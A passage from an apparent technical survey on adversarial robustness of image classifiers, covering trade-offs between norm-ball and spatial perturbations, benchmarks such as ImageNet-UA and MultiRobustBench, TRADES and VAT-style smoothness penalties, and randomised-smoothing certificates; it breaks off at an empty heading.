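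But the factor can be large. Across an L2 ball of radius 0.5, the scores of both classifiers in the table vary by 1. Across an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, the first score varies by 0.06 and the second by 3.5. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may not hold for neural networks. But for each of two training sets, they measured variation in 315 saved versions of a network and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope could bound one kind of variation by the other. They measured variation only across L2 and L-infinity balls.

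### Shifts, rotations, colour changes and fog

In an image of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, a sideways shift of one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, provided the column that leaves one edge returns at the other. A person still sees the same stripes, but the distance between the two images is 1 in L-infinity, 55.4 in L2 and 3,072 in L1, the largest possible in each norm.

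Few photographs are that extreme, but a one-pixel shift can exceed 8/255 in much milder ones. Away from the image border, the shift stays within 8/255 only if no two neighbouring pixels in the direction of the shift differ by more than that. Even a smooth fade from black to white across 32 columns exceeds this limit, since each column differs from the next by 1/31, or about 8.2/255. When a sharp edge between black and white runs from top to bottom, moving it one pixel changes 96 numbers by 1, which is an L2 distance of 9.8.

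Rotating a picture moves the pixels farthest from its centre the most. Near the middle of each side of a CIFAR-10 picture, a turn of 3.6 degrees moves pixels by about one position, and a turn of 30 degrees moves them by about eight. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, compared every CIFAR-10 test picture with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy of itself. None of the copies fell within the usual L1, L2 or L-infinity limits on allowed changes. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) adds that shifts of equal size in opposite directions can produce different L-infinity distances.

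Unless they are very slight, colour changes and fog fall outside the ball because they change many pixel values at once. Brightening a whole picture by 0.1 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.1, over three times the usual limit, and an L2 distance of 5.5. Fog that mixes in 20% white raises a black pixel by 0.2.

Rotations and shifts have only three adjustable quantities (one angle and two offsets), while a norm ball has 3,072. The rotated and shifted versions of a picture form a thin, curved surface that soon leaves the ball, and the ball is full of noisy pictures that no rotation or shift could produce. Neither set contains the other, so perfect smoothness over one does not guarantee smoothness over most of the other.

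A model may still happen to do well outside its ball. Dai and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 changes, and it kept 66.7% accuracy under an L2 attack. Accuracy fell only to 66.5% when the attacker could also recolour the pictures, but it fell to 0.8% when the attacker could warp them.

Training a model to resist one set of changes can even make it worse at resisting another. Engstrom and colleagues used rotations and shifts to attack several networks, including some trained to resist L-infinity changes. On CIFAR-10, this training raised accuracy under attack slightly, from 2.8% to 6.0%. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. Most of that drop came from shifts. Under shifts alone, the ordinary network scored 89.8% and the L-infinity network 34.1%, while under rotations alone they scored about the same.

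### A trade-off that no classifier can escape

Could one model be robust to both kinds of change if training covered both? Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data the answer is no. They used a simple artificial dataset with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

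$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

Suppose p₀ is 0.95, α is 2 and there are 10,000 weak features, so η is 0.02. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its average differs from zero by only 0.02 while its standard deviation is 1. But the sum of all 10,000 features has an average of 200 in the direction of the correct class and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time.

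A classifier can rely on the strong feature or on the sum, much like the two linear classifiers above. An L-infinity change of 2η, or 0.04, hardly affects the strong feature but moves the sum by 400, enough to flip the sign of its average. An L1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but moves the sum by at most 2.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier, linear or not, can resist both L-infinity changes of up to 2η and L1 changes of up to 2. Its error rates under the two must average at least 50%, which a model that always gives the same answer can match.

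The proof compares two attacks:

1. Take an input from class +1 and subtract 2η from each weak feature. The strong feature still points to +1, but the weak ones now look exactly like those of class −1.
2. Take an input from class −1 and flip its strong feature. The strong feature now points to +1, and the weak ones still look like class −1.

The two attacks produce inputs with identical distributions but opposite correct answers, so any answer that is right under one attack is wrong under the other. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%. The strongest attacks within the limits are at least as damaging as these two.

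A second theorem covers L-infinity and spatial changes. The features lie on a grid, the strong feature is a noisy value around y, and a rotation or shift moves it to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels each way give 49 positions. A model can resist these moves by ignoring every position the strong feature might occupy, but it then depends on weak features that an L-infinity attacker can reverse. If it uses the strong feature instead, the spatial attacker can hide that feature among the weak ones. The average error must be at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For 49 positions, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh calculated a minimum of about 42.5%, although a separate model for each attack can keep the error below 10%.

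### Trade-offs in trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh tested whether real networks behave this way by training them on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, L1 changes of up to 2000/255 (about 7.8), or whichever of the two did more damage to each picture. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both kinds of attack.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity attack | L1 attack | Both |
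|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Worse of the two | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Without a trade-off, the last model could have matched the specialists and scored up to 66.2% in the final column, but it scored about five points lower. The failures are also lopsided, although the linear example would suggest failures in both directions. The L1 network kept much of its L-infinity robustness, but the L-infinity network had little protection against L1. More recent models show a similar weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten published models and found that those trained on L-infinity were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

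The trade-off was much larger on MNIST. Networks trained against attacks in a single norm resisted those attacks on 91.1% of digits for L-infinity, 78.5% for L1 and 71.8% for L2. A network trained on the worst of the three attacks for each digit resisted all three on only 52.4% of digits.

Gradient masking was part of the cause. The first layer of the L-infinity network learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, the limit of its training attack. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an L-infinity attack with that limit can't raise them past the threshold. An L2 attack can, by concentrating its changes on a few pixels, but the gradient below the threshold gives almost no information about which pixels to choose. The network kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD in L2, compared with 74.7% for the network trained on L2, but an attack that used only the model's outputs cut its accuracy to 14.0%. The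 networks trained on all three norms also learned to ignore low pixel values.

### How far the theorem reaches

Tramèr and Boneh warn that their data is far simpler than real images and doesn't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Even within their model, the impossibility result depends on the attack limits. They describe a classifier that counts only the strong feature's sign, not its size, which caps the damage from changing it. With an L-infinity limit of 1.5η instead of 2η, and an L1 limit of 3, its error is at most 35% under whichever attack is worse. An attacker who combines the two, using two-thirds of the L-infinity limit and one-third of the L1 limit, can still erase all the information and force an error of 50%.

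The proof applies only if an L-infinity change and an L1 change can make two inputs of opposite classes identical. Photographs are probably too far apart for that. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that, apart from a few noisy examples, pictures from different classes in four datasets were separated by three to seven times the usual attack radius. That finding covers one norm at a time, but a rough calculation can cover both. If two CIFAR-10 pictures differ by an average of 0.1 per color value, their total difference is 307. An L-infinity change of 8/255 can remove at most 96 of that, and an L1 change of 12 can't remove the remaining 211. A classifier that resists both attacks on such pictures therefore exists in principle, but it is harder to train one that also works on new pictures. The CIFAR-10 networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on two attacks reached 100% accuracy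 in training and lost accuracy only on new pictures.

Real attacks can also leave traces that the artificial data doesn't have. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture, for example, leaves black corners. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a system could use these corners to send rotated pictures to one specialist model and the rest to another, and so do as well on average as the two specialists. Their own networks didn't learn to do this.

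Rowe and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about smoothness penalties, because they trained models with TRADES on CIFAR-10, kept the KL penalty at a weight of 6, and changed only the perturbation set. The perturbations were rotations of up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to three pixels, and L-infinity changes of up to 0.031.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity attack | Rotations and shifts | Worse of the two |
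|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, L-infinity | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 10.6% |
| TRADES, rotations and shifts | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, worse of the two | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 49.9% |

Smoothness under rotations and shifts gave no protection against L-infinity changes, and smoothness under L-infinity changes made rotations and shifts more damaging. But the network trained on both kinds of change lost only 2.3 and 4.6 points compared with the networks trained on only one, where the theorem would have predicted a collapse. Most of the failure in the two middle rows therefore comes from training that left out one kind of change, and only a small part comes from a conflict between the two goals.

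A defense that covers each set of changes separately can still fail against combinations of them. When the attacker rotated and shifted a picture and then added an L-infinity change, the last network's accuracy fell from 49.9% to 14.3%. Tramèr and Boneh found a smaller drop, from 65.7% to 56.0%, when attackers had to split one budget between the two kinds of change. Blending L-infinity and L1 changes lowered accuracy by only about three points, which fits their proof that such blends don't help attackers against linear classifiers.

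Newer work also suggests that the conflict varies from case to case. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training on each of 21 attacks affected a CIFAR-10 model's robustness to the others. Training on norm-ball attacks helped against most semantic attacks, which alter properties such as colour or angle, but training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-ball attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together from 15.9% to 18.2%, and also improved accuracy in each norm separately. In the rankings of *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), one model trained on L-infinity attacks ranked first in that norm but in the bottom half in the others, while three ImageNet models ranked near the top in all four norms tested.

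## How trained models fare against attack families they never saw

A model's accuracy under a new attack is hard to interpret without two comparisons. Comparing it with an ordinary model's accuracy shows whether adversarial training helped, and comparing it with the accuracy of a model trained on the new attack shows how much better it could have been. ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that includes the fog attack mentioned earlier, was designed with both comparisons in mind.

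Two different benchmarks share this name. The original, by Kang and colleagues, appeared in 2019 and, as revised, uses six unforeseen attacks on 100 ImageNet classes. A later version, led by Maximilian Kaufmann with Kang and colleagues, expanded it to nineteen attacks outside the norm balls and to all 1,000 classes. It also changed the scoring, so a score of 14 in one version doesn't mean the same as 14 in the other.

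### Building and scoring the attacks

PGD normally adjusts the pixels themselves. Most ImageNet-UA attacks instead adjust a set of numbers δ that control some visual effect, and a function A applies the effect to the picture:

$$x'=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

In the elastic attack, δ is a field of small arrows that move the pixels. Smoothing the field makes neighbouring pixels move together, so the picture warps. In the JPEG attack, δ changes the frequency values that the JPEG format uses to store small patches of a picture. The snow attack adjusts the intensity and direction of artificial snowflakes, and the Gabor attack overlays a patterned noise. Because A is differentiable, the attacker can follow gradients with respect to δ just as PGD follows them with respect to pixels. The limit ε applies to δ, so even a small δ can take the picture far outside the usual norm balls.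 (The sixth attack in the original version is an ordinary L1 attack.)

An ε of 2 means something different for warping than for snow, so each attack needs its own range of sizes. Kang and colleagues calibrated the sizes using models trained against each attack. The range starts where such a model's accuracy is still within three points of the 87% that an ordinary model reaches on clean pictures. It ends where the trained model's accuracy falls below 25%, or where the pictures start to confuse people. They chose six sizes per attack from this range so that the trained models' accuracies matched those for the L-infinity attack as closely as possible.

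The choice of attack sizes can change the conclusion. In an earlier paper, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) deliberately used mismatched size ranges, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were. In the original ImageNet-UA, a model trained on L2 changes seemed to resist warping well until the warps became large.

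The score for a model M against an attack A is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack A, and ATA is the best accuracy that training against A achieved at the same attack size. For the Gabor attack, the six ATA values are 84.0, 79.8, 79.8, 66.2, 44.7 and 14.6, which sum to 369.1. A model with accuracies of 80, 70, 50, 20, 5 and 0 at those sizes would score 100 × 225/369.1, or about 61. The final score is the average over the six attacks.

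This formula gives more weight to small distortions because their ATA values are highest. Against the L-infinity attack, a model could match the specialists at the four smaller sizes, get every picture wrong at the two largest, and still score 85.

### L-infinity and L2 training compared

Kang and colleagues trained 48 models, each against one of eight attacks at a particular size. Training mostly used ten attack steps and testing used 200. Each attack pushed the model towards a randomly chosen wrong class. The table shows some of the models trained against L-infinity or L2 attacks, with sizes measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. An L2 change of 2,400, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in an image, alters each value by about 6.

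| Training | Size | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity | 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity | 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity | 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity | 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 | 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| L2 | 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
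| L2 | 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2 | 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

All the trained models beat the ordinary one on unforeseen attacks, and the best L-infinity model scored three times as high, so the benefit of training does transfer. But increasing the L-infinity training size from 4 to 16 raised the score against L-infinity attacks by 17 points and lowered the score against unforeseen attacks by almost 5. A designer who tested only against L-infinity attacks would therefore choose the model that does worse against unforeseen ones.

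Strengthening L2 training kept helping for longer than strengthening L-infinity training did. The L2 model at size 1,200 beat the L-infinity model at size 8 on both clean images and unforeseen attacks. With weaker training, the two methods performed about the same. Interpolation between the rows suggests that an L2 model with 83.9% clean accuracy would score about 42.3, the same as the L-infinity model at size 4.

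L2 training substantially raised the score against every unforeseen attack except fog. The gains extended to warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like a small L2 change. Models trained against a specific attack still did far better against it. For each attack, the highest score in the study was above 80 and often above 90, while the best L2 model averaged 50.7. Training on both L2 and L-infinity changes took twice the computation and raised that average only to 50.9.

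### The expanded version of ImageNet-UA

The expanded benchmark scores models on eight core attacks. Four of them (JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor) are versions of attacks in the original benchmark. The other four are wood, glitch, kaleidoscope and pixel. The wood attack overlays a pattern like wood grain, and the glitch attack splits the picture into horizontal bands and shifts their colours. The kaleidoscope attack adds coloured polygons, and the pixel attack makes parts of the picture blocky. Eleven more attacks, including fog, are available for tuning defences.

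The main score, UA2, is the plain average of a model's accuracies under the eight attacks at one medium strength. It isn't divided by a specialist's accuracy, so it doesn't show how much better a specialist would do. The next table gives accuracies for three versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

| Test | Ordinary training | L-infinity training, 8/255 | L2 training, size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
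| Clean pictures | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| L-infinity attack, 4/255 | 0.0% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| UA2 | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

L-infinity training gave the network partial protection against wood, glitch and snow, and almost none against kaleidoscope and Gabor. Kang and colleagues conclude from the UA2 scores that L2 training is the stronger baseline, but its whole lead here comes from the JPEG attack. Without JPEG, the L-infinity model averages 10.4% and the L2 model 10.2%.

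L-infinity training does not always leave a network weak against JPEG attacks. Two more modern networks trained on L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 kept 39.0% and 52.6% accuracy under that attack. On CIFAR-10, L2 training scored 45.8% and L-infinity training 41.5%, but the L2 advantage disappeared when both used a much larger set of computer-generated pictures, with scores of 51.2% and 51.5%. L2 training is a sensible default, but the evidence that it is better in general is weaker than the headline scores suggest.

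Some models did well on UA2 without any adversarial training. A large ConvNeXt-V2, a recent design of image network, scored 17.7% on UA2 and 0.0% under the L-infinity attack. These models also differ from L-infinity-trained ones in design, size and pretraining, so their scores don't show that L-infinity training is useless. A fairer comparison is between two ConvNeXt networks of about the same size. The ordinary one scored 9.7% on UA2, and the one trained on L-infinity changes scored 22.3%.

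DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures, has the top score, 27.7%, but this may be too high. The model kept 15.3% accuracy under PGD with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, but AutoAttack's stronger gradient attacks cut this to 0.0%. The same attacks lowered the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Since the eight unforeseen attacks also search with PGD, they may also fail to find some of DINOv2's errors.

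### Average and worst-case results on CIFAR-10

A model can fail completely against one attack and still have a good average score, so *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) reported both average and worst-case results. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. The kinds include attacks limited by each of the three norms, recolouring, two sorts of warping, two JPEG attacks and one attack limited by LPIPS, a distance meant to approximate human perception.

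The ratio for each attack is the model's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a small network trained on that attack at the same strength, multiplied by 100. The average score is the mean of these ratios, and the worst-case score is the lowest (clean pictures count as one more case).

A model trained on all three norms with extra data had the best average, 67.76. A TRADES model trained only on L2 changes of up to 0.5, with a million synthetic images added, came second with 65.44. It beat the three-norm model without extra data, which scored 63.54, so training on more kinds of change is evidently not the only way to raise the average.

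No model had a worst-case score above 3.30. Since the specialists' accuracy can't exceed 100%, each model got at most 3.3% of pictures right under at least one attack. Random guessing among ten classes would get 10% right. A model can do worse than that because an attacker can steer it towards wrong answers, which doesn't work against random guessing.

The trained models did worst against warping attacks. The best average score was 38.48 against the elastic attack and 50.35 against StAdv, another warping attack. This fits the earlier finding by Dai and colleagues that an L2-trained network resists recolouring but fails against warping.

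In separate training runs, Dai and colleagues found that longer training on L-infinity or L2 changes raised the average score, while the worst-case score dropped quickly during the first 50 epochs. They point out that an untrained network is more or less guessing, so even the worst attack leaves its score near 10%. As it trains, it learns features that help with ordinary pictures but that an attacker can exploit. Extra data also raised the average but did little for the worst case. Larger networks, which usually do better against a single norm, generally did worse than smaller ones against the full set of attacks.

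None of the 16 models is undefended, so the scores show how far each model falls short of the specialists, but not how much its training helped compared with no defence.

### Training that makes another attack easier

One MNIST model shows the range of possible outcomes. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary network and the model that Mądry and colleagues had trained on L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They used several attacks in each norm and counted a digit as broken if any succeeded.

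| Allowed change | Ordinary network | L-infinity-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| L-infinity, up to 0.3 | 0% | 88% |
| L2, up to 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| Any change to at most 12 pixels | 19% | 0% |

Training gave strong protection against attacks in the norm it used and some protection against L2 attacks, but it made the network easier to fool by changing a few pixels. An attacker had to change a median of nine pixels to fool the ordinary network and four to fool the trained one.

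The L2 weakness was easy to miss. Mądry and colleagues had reported that the model retained "quite good accuracy" for L2 changes as large as 4.5. When Schott and colleagues tested it with a limit of 1.5, accuracy was 88% under a standard gradient attack but 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's final answers. A longer search can also find a smaller change that works. In one example from *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018), 1,000 attack steps turned a 0 into a 5 with an L2 change of 4.4, and 10,000 steps did it with a change of 2.1. Tramèr and Boneh identified the likely cause in their own MNIST networks, which learned to ignore faint pixels and so hid the useful gradients.

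Rounding pixels to black or white has much the same effect without adversarial training. An ordinary network with this one change kept 64% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but only 3% under L2 attacks, compared with 8% for the unmodified network. High L-infinity robustness on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what digits look like.

Adversarial training sometimes helps against rotations and shifts and sometimes hurts. In the experiments above, Engstrom and colleagues found that L-infinity training helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but did serious damage on MNIST, while Rowe and colleagues found that TRADES did moderate damage on CIFAR-10. The 2025 and 2026 measurements across many attacks are also mixed, so the effect probably depends on the dataset and training method.

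Kang and colleagues found that training on large warps lowered accuracy against all the other kinds of attack they tested, but figures from the original ImageNet-UA suggest that a model trained this way still resists L-infinity attacks considerably better than an ordinary model. As the size of the warps in training rose from 2 to 8, the score against L-infinity attacks fell from 37 to 31, while an ordinary model scored 7.3.

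### How fair the comparisons are

Adversarially trained models are less accurate than ordinary ones even without an attack. The L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 in the expanded ImageNet-UA misclassifies 45.5% of unattacked images. Kang and colleagues also tested models on unoptimised versions of their attacks, in which the snow or warping was random. The ordinary network averaged 55.2% accuracy, the L-infinity network 40.6% and the L2 network 43.2%.

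The apparent harm from training disappears once each network is compared with its own clean accuracy. Without optimisation, the three networks kept 73%, 74% and 77% of their clean accuracy. With it, they kept 2%, 18% and 25%. Whether an adversarially trained model is the better choice therefore depends on whether someone is searching for its errors. Against ordinary bad weather, the loss of clean accuracy may outweigh the benefit.

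Most of these tests rely on gradients, so gradient masking could make some models look more robust than they are. In 2019, Kang and colleagues were not confident that even 100 steps were enough to find the worst warp. Dai and colleagues left AutoAttack's output-only attack out of MultiRobustBench to save time. A better search could only lower the scores, so the finding that no model is robust to everything would still hold. The ranking of the models is less certain, because a stronger attack might lower some scores much more than others.

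The specialists used as a reference are imperfect too. If training against a difficult attack works badly, the specialist's accuracy is low, which raises every other model's score against that attack.

A classifier shouldn't be penalised for failing to recognise a picture that people can't recognise either. In the expanded ImageNet-UA, four people labelled each picture, and the majority answer was right for 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the only attack that reduced human accuracy below 90%, to 80.2%, and people marked 16% of those pictures as corrupted or ambiguous. People chose from a list of possible labels, which is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, but the gap between their 91.2% and the best model's 27.7% is still very large.

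The strongest settings in MultiRobustBench are harder to justify as small changes. They go up to 0.1 in L-infinity and 2.5 in L2, about three and five times the usual limits. Scoring against specialists partly corrects for this, since a specialist also does badly when a picture is no longer recognizable. But the worst-case score depends on a single attack at a single strength, so one extreme setting can determine it.

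### TRADES and what it suggests about VAT

Most of the models above were trained on attacks against the true label, but TRADES uses a KL penalty like VAT's. In the expanded benchmark's CIFAR-10 results, TRADES trained with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 scored 41.4%. Ordinary adversarial training at the same limit scored 39.8% in one comparison and 41.5% in another, while an undefended network scored 7.4%. Both methods gave partial protection, though the models were still wrong more than half the time. Replacing the loss on the true label with a smoothness penalty made little difference to accuracy under unforeseen attacks.

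In MultiRobustBench, Dai and colleagues measured how sharply a model's accuracy can change between a training attack and another attack of similar difficulty. TRADES had a small advantage over ordinary adversarial training on this one measure, where lower is better, scoring 2,164 against 2,310 for L-infinity models and 940 against 1,110 for L2 models.

Manifold regularisation, another smoothness regulariser on the same list, uses random changes instead of searching for damaging ones. It penalises differences in which of the network's units switch on, as well as the network's overall sensitivity to L2 changes. It had the third-best worst-case score, 2.47, and ranked fourth or fifth on average, ahead of most of the adversarially trained models. Its clean accuracy was only 72.14%, and the missing output-only attack is a particular concern because the model wasn't trained against attacks. Still,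 these results suggest that a smoothness penalty can be of some use against many attacks without being tied to a particular one.

None of these studies tested VAT. The robustness test by Miyato and colleagues used only virtual adversarial examples, the kind that VAT trains on, so any conclusion about how VAT handles unforeseen attacks must be inferred from related methods. VAT's use of an L2 ball may help slightly, given how L2-trained models did on ImageNet-UA, but its quick search is a disadvantage. The L2 models in these benchmarks were trained on attacks of ten or more steps and were robust inside their own ball. The one-step models of Zhai and colleagues, which resemble VAT, had almost no robustness even there. If VAT is similarly weak inside its own ball, it has little robustness to transfer to fog, snow or warping, and would probably do worse than TRADES against them.

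## What smoothness can guarantee, and the errors it can cause

If a model is smooth over every change an attacker may make to an input, the attacker can't find many errors. A short inequality makes this precise and is the best argument for VAT-style training.

### The accuracy-plus-stability bound

Take a picture x with true label y, and let B(x) be the perturbation set around it, including x itself. An attack succeeds if the model f gives a wrong answer for some x′ in B(x). In that case, either f was already wrong on x, or it was right on x and its answer changes at x′. Therefore

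$$\Pr[\text{attack succeeds}]\ \le\ \Pr[f(x)\neq y]\;+\;\Pr[f(x')\neq f(x)\text{ for some }x'\in B(x)]$$

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second measures instability and can be computed without labels. Uesato and colleagues derived the inequality to motivate their training method, and Zhai and colleagues proved a version of it as a theorem.

Leaving out the label can make the bound looser, because the second term can then include pictures that the model already gets wrong. For example, the model from Mądry's group has a total error of 54% under attack, of which 13 points are ordinary mistakes. Suppose an attack can also change the model's answers on pictures that make up 10 of those 13 points. The second term is then 41 + 10 = 51%, and the bound is 13 + 51 = 64%.

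The theorem replaces the ordinary error with the error on n labelled training examples plus two corrections. One is 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 10,000 labels and δ = 1%, this adds 4.9 percentage points. The other is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well models of the chosen type can fit random labels. If a network is large enough to memorise random labels, this correction is close to 1 and the bound gives no useful limit on the error. The theorem is more useful for deciding what training should minimise than for calculating a model's error.

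The inequality counts changed answers, while VAT penalises KL divergence, but the two are easy to connect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the top two classes. The smallest shift that can change the answer moves both to their average and leaves the other classes alone. Its divergence is

$$p_1\ln\frac{2p_1}{p_1+p_2}+p_2\ln\frac{2p_2}{p_1+p_2}$$

For a prediction of 0.9 cat and 0.1 dog, the answer must stay "cat" if the largest divergence anywhere in B(x) is below 0.368. For a prediction of 0.6 and 0.4, the threshold is only 0.020. A low enough divergence therefore guarantees a stable answer, provided it is the largest in B(x).

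### Where the bound stops applying

VAT's search returns one point in the ball, where the divergence may be well below the maximum. The bound is guaranteed only if its second term is at least that maximum, so VAT's penalty can't be used for that term. The one-step model that collapsed in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments had an error of 13.3% under its training attack and 100% under PGD. In such cases, a longer search or an attack that avoids misleading gradients finds instability that the model already had, which is consistent with the inequality. PGD with more steps estimates the maximum better than VAT's search does, but still underestimates it.

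Fog and rotations, however, lie outside B(x). Covering them would require including them in B(x) and measuring the instability again.

Both terms are also averages over the distribution that the test pictures come from, but training lowers the penalty only at the training pictures. Under attack, the model from Mądry's group is nearly 100% accurate on its training pictures but only 46% accurate on test pictures, even though both sets come from the same source. Pictures from another source could be harder still, and the bound for the original distribution doesn't cover them.

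The inequality also assumes that the change leaves the correct label the same, because it compares the answer at x′ with y, the label of the original picture. If the change turns a 3 into a 5, "3" still counts as correct.

### Randomised smoothing

Guaranteeing an answer requires an upper bound on the worst case. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures with both a correct answer and such a guarantee. *LiST* (2026) explains that it can't exceed the true robust accuracy, which can't exceed the accuracy under any particular attack.

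Randomised smoothing obtains a guarantee by changing how the classifier makes its predictions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any network f. They make many copies of a picture, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and run f on each copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the most common answer. If f gives the top class with a probability of at least p_A, and every other class with a probability of at most p_B, then g's answer can't change within an L2 distance of

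$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

If an attacker moves the picture by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by the same amount. The proof considers the worst possible f, which is right on 99% of the original cloud but on as little as possible of the shifted one. This f makes its 1% of errors where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. For two Gaussian clouds, that relative density depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, 2.33σ from the original picture. A shift of 0.3, or 1.2σ, leaves the boundary 1.13σ away, so f is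 still right on 87% of the copies. After a shift of 0.58, the cloud is centred on the boundary and the vote is tied.

The proof uses only f's answers on noisy copies. It doesn't need gradients or a search for a damaging change, so gradient masking can't inflate the result. The noise is also far larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical L2 length of about 13.9, which is 24 times the guaranteed radius. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training with random noise gave little protection on MNIST, but randomised smoothing also uses noise at prediction time, and its guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network alone.

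An L2 radius of 0.58 guarantees the answer when every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture changes by up to 0.58/√3,072, or about 2.7/255. That is a third of the usual L-infinity limit. Better mathematics alone wouldn't extend the guarantee, because Cohen and colleagues proved that it is tight. For any change longer than R, there is some network with the same vote shares for which the smoothed answer would be different. (A particular network may still resist longer changes, but showing that would take more information than the votes.)

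The exact probabilities are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from samples. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. For a lower limit of 99%, the top class needs about 99.1% of the votes. Certifying one picture on one graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies can't prove that the probability is 1, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ.

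Prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies, but the classifier abstains if the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by altering a picture, within the certified radius, so that the vote is nearly tied. The classifier then gives no answer, which in some uses may be nearly as bad as a wrong one.

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report that with σ = 0.25, one CIFAR-10 classifier had a certified accuracy of 57.0% at radius 0.5 and 0% at radius 1. With σ = 1, the figures were 32.2% and 19.3%. They add a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each picture. If an attacker could alter that choice, the original proof would no longer apply, so they also certify the choice and use the smaller of the two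 radii.

The second model's training includes a KL penalty that keeps its predictions consistent under random noise. The penalty closely resembles VAT, but it only helps the model achieve larger certified radii. The guarantee comes from counting votes after training, and would be just as valid if the training had gone badly.

### Lipschitz bounds

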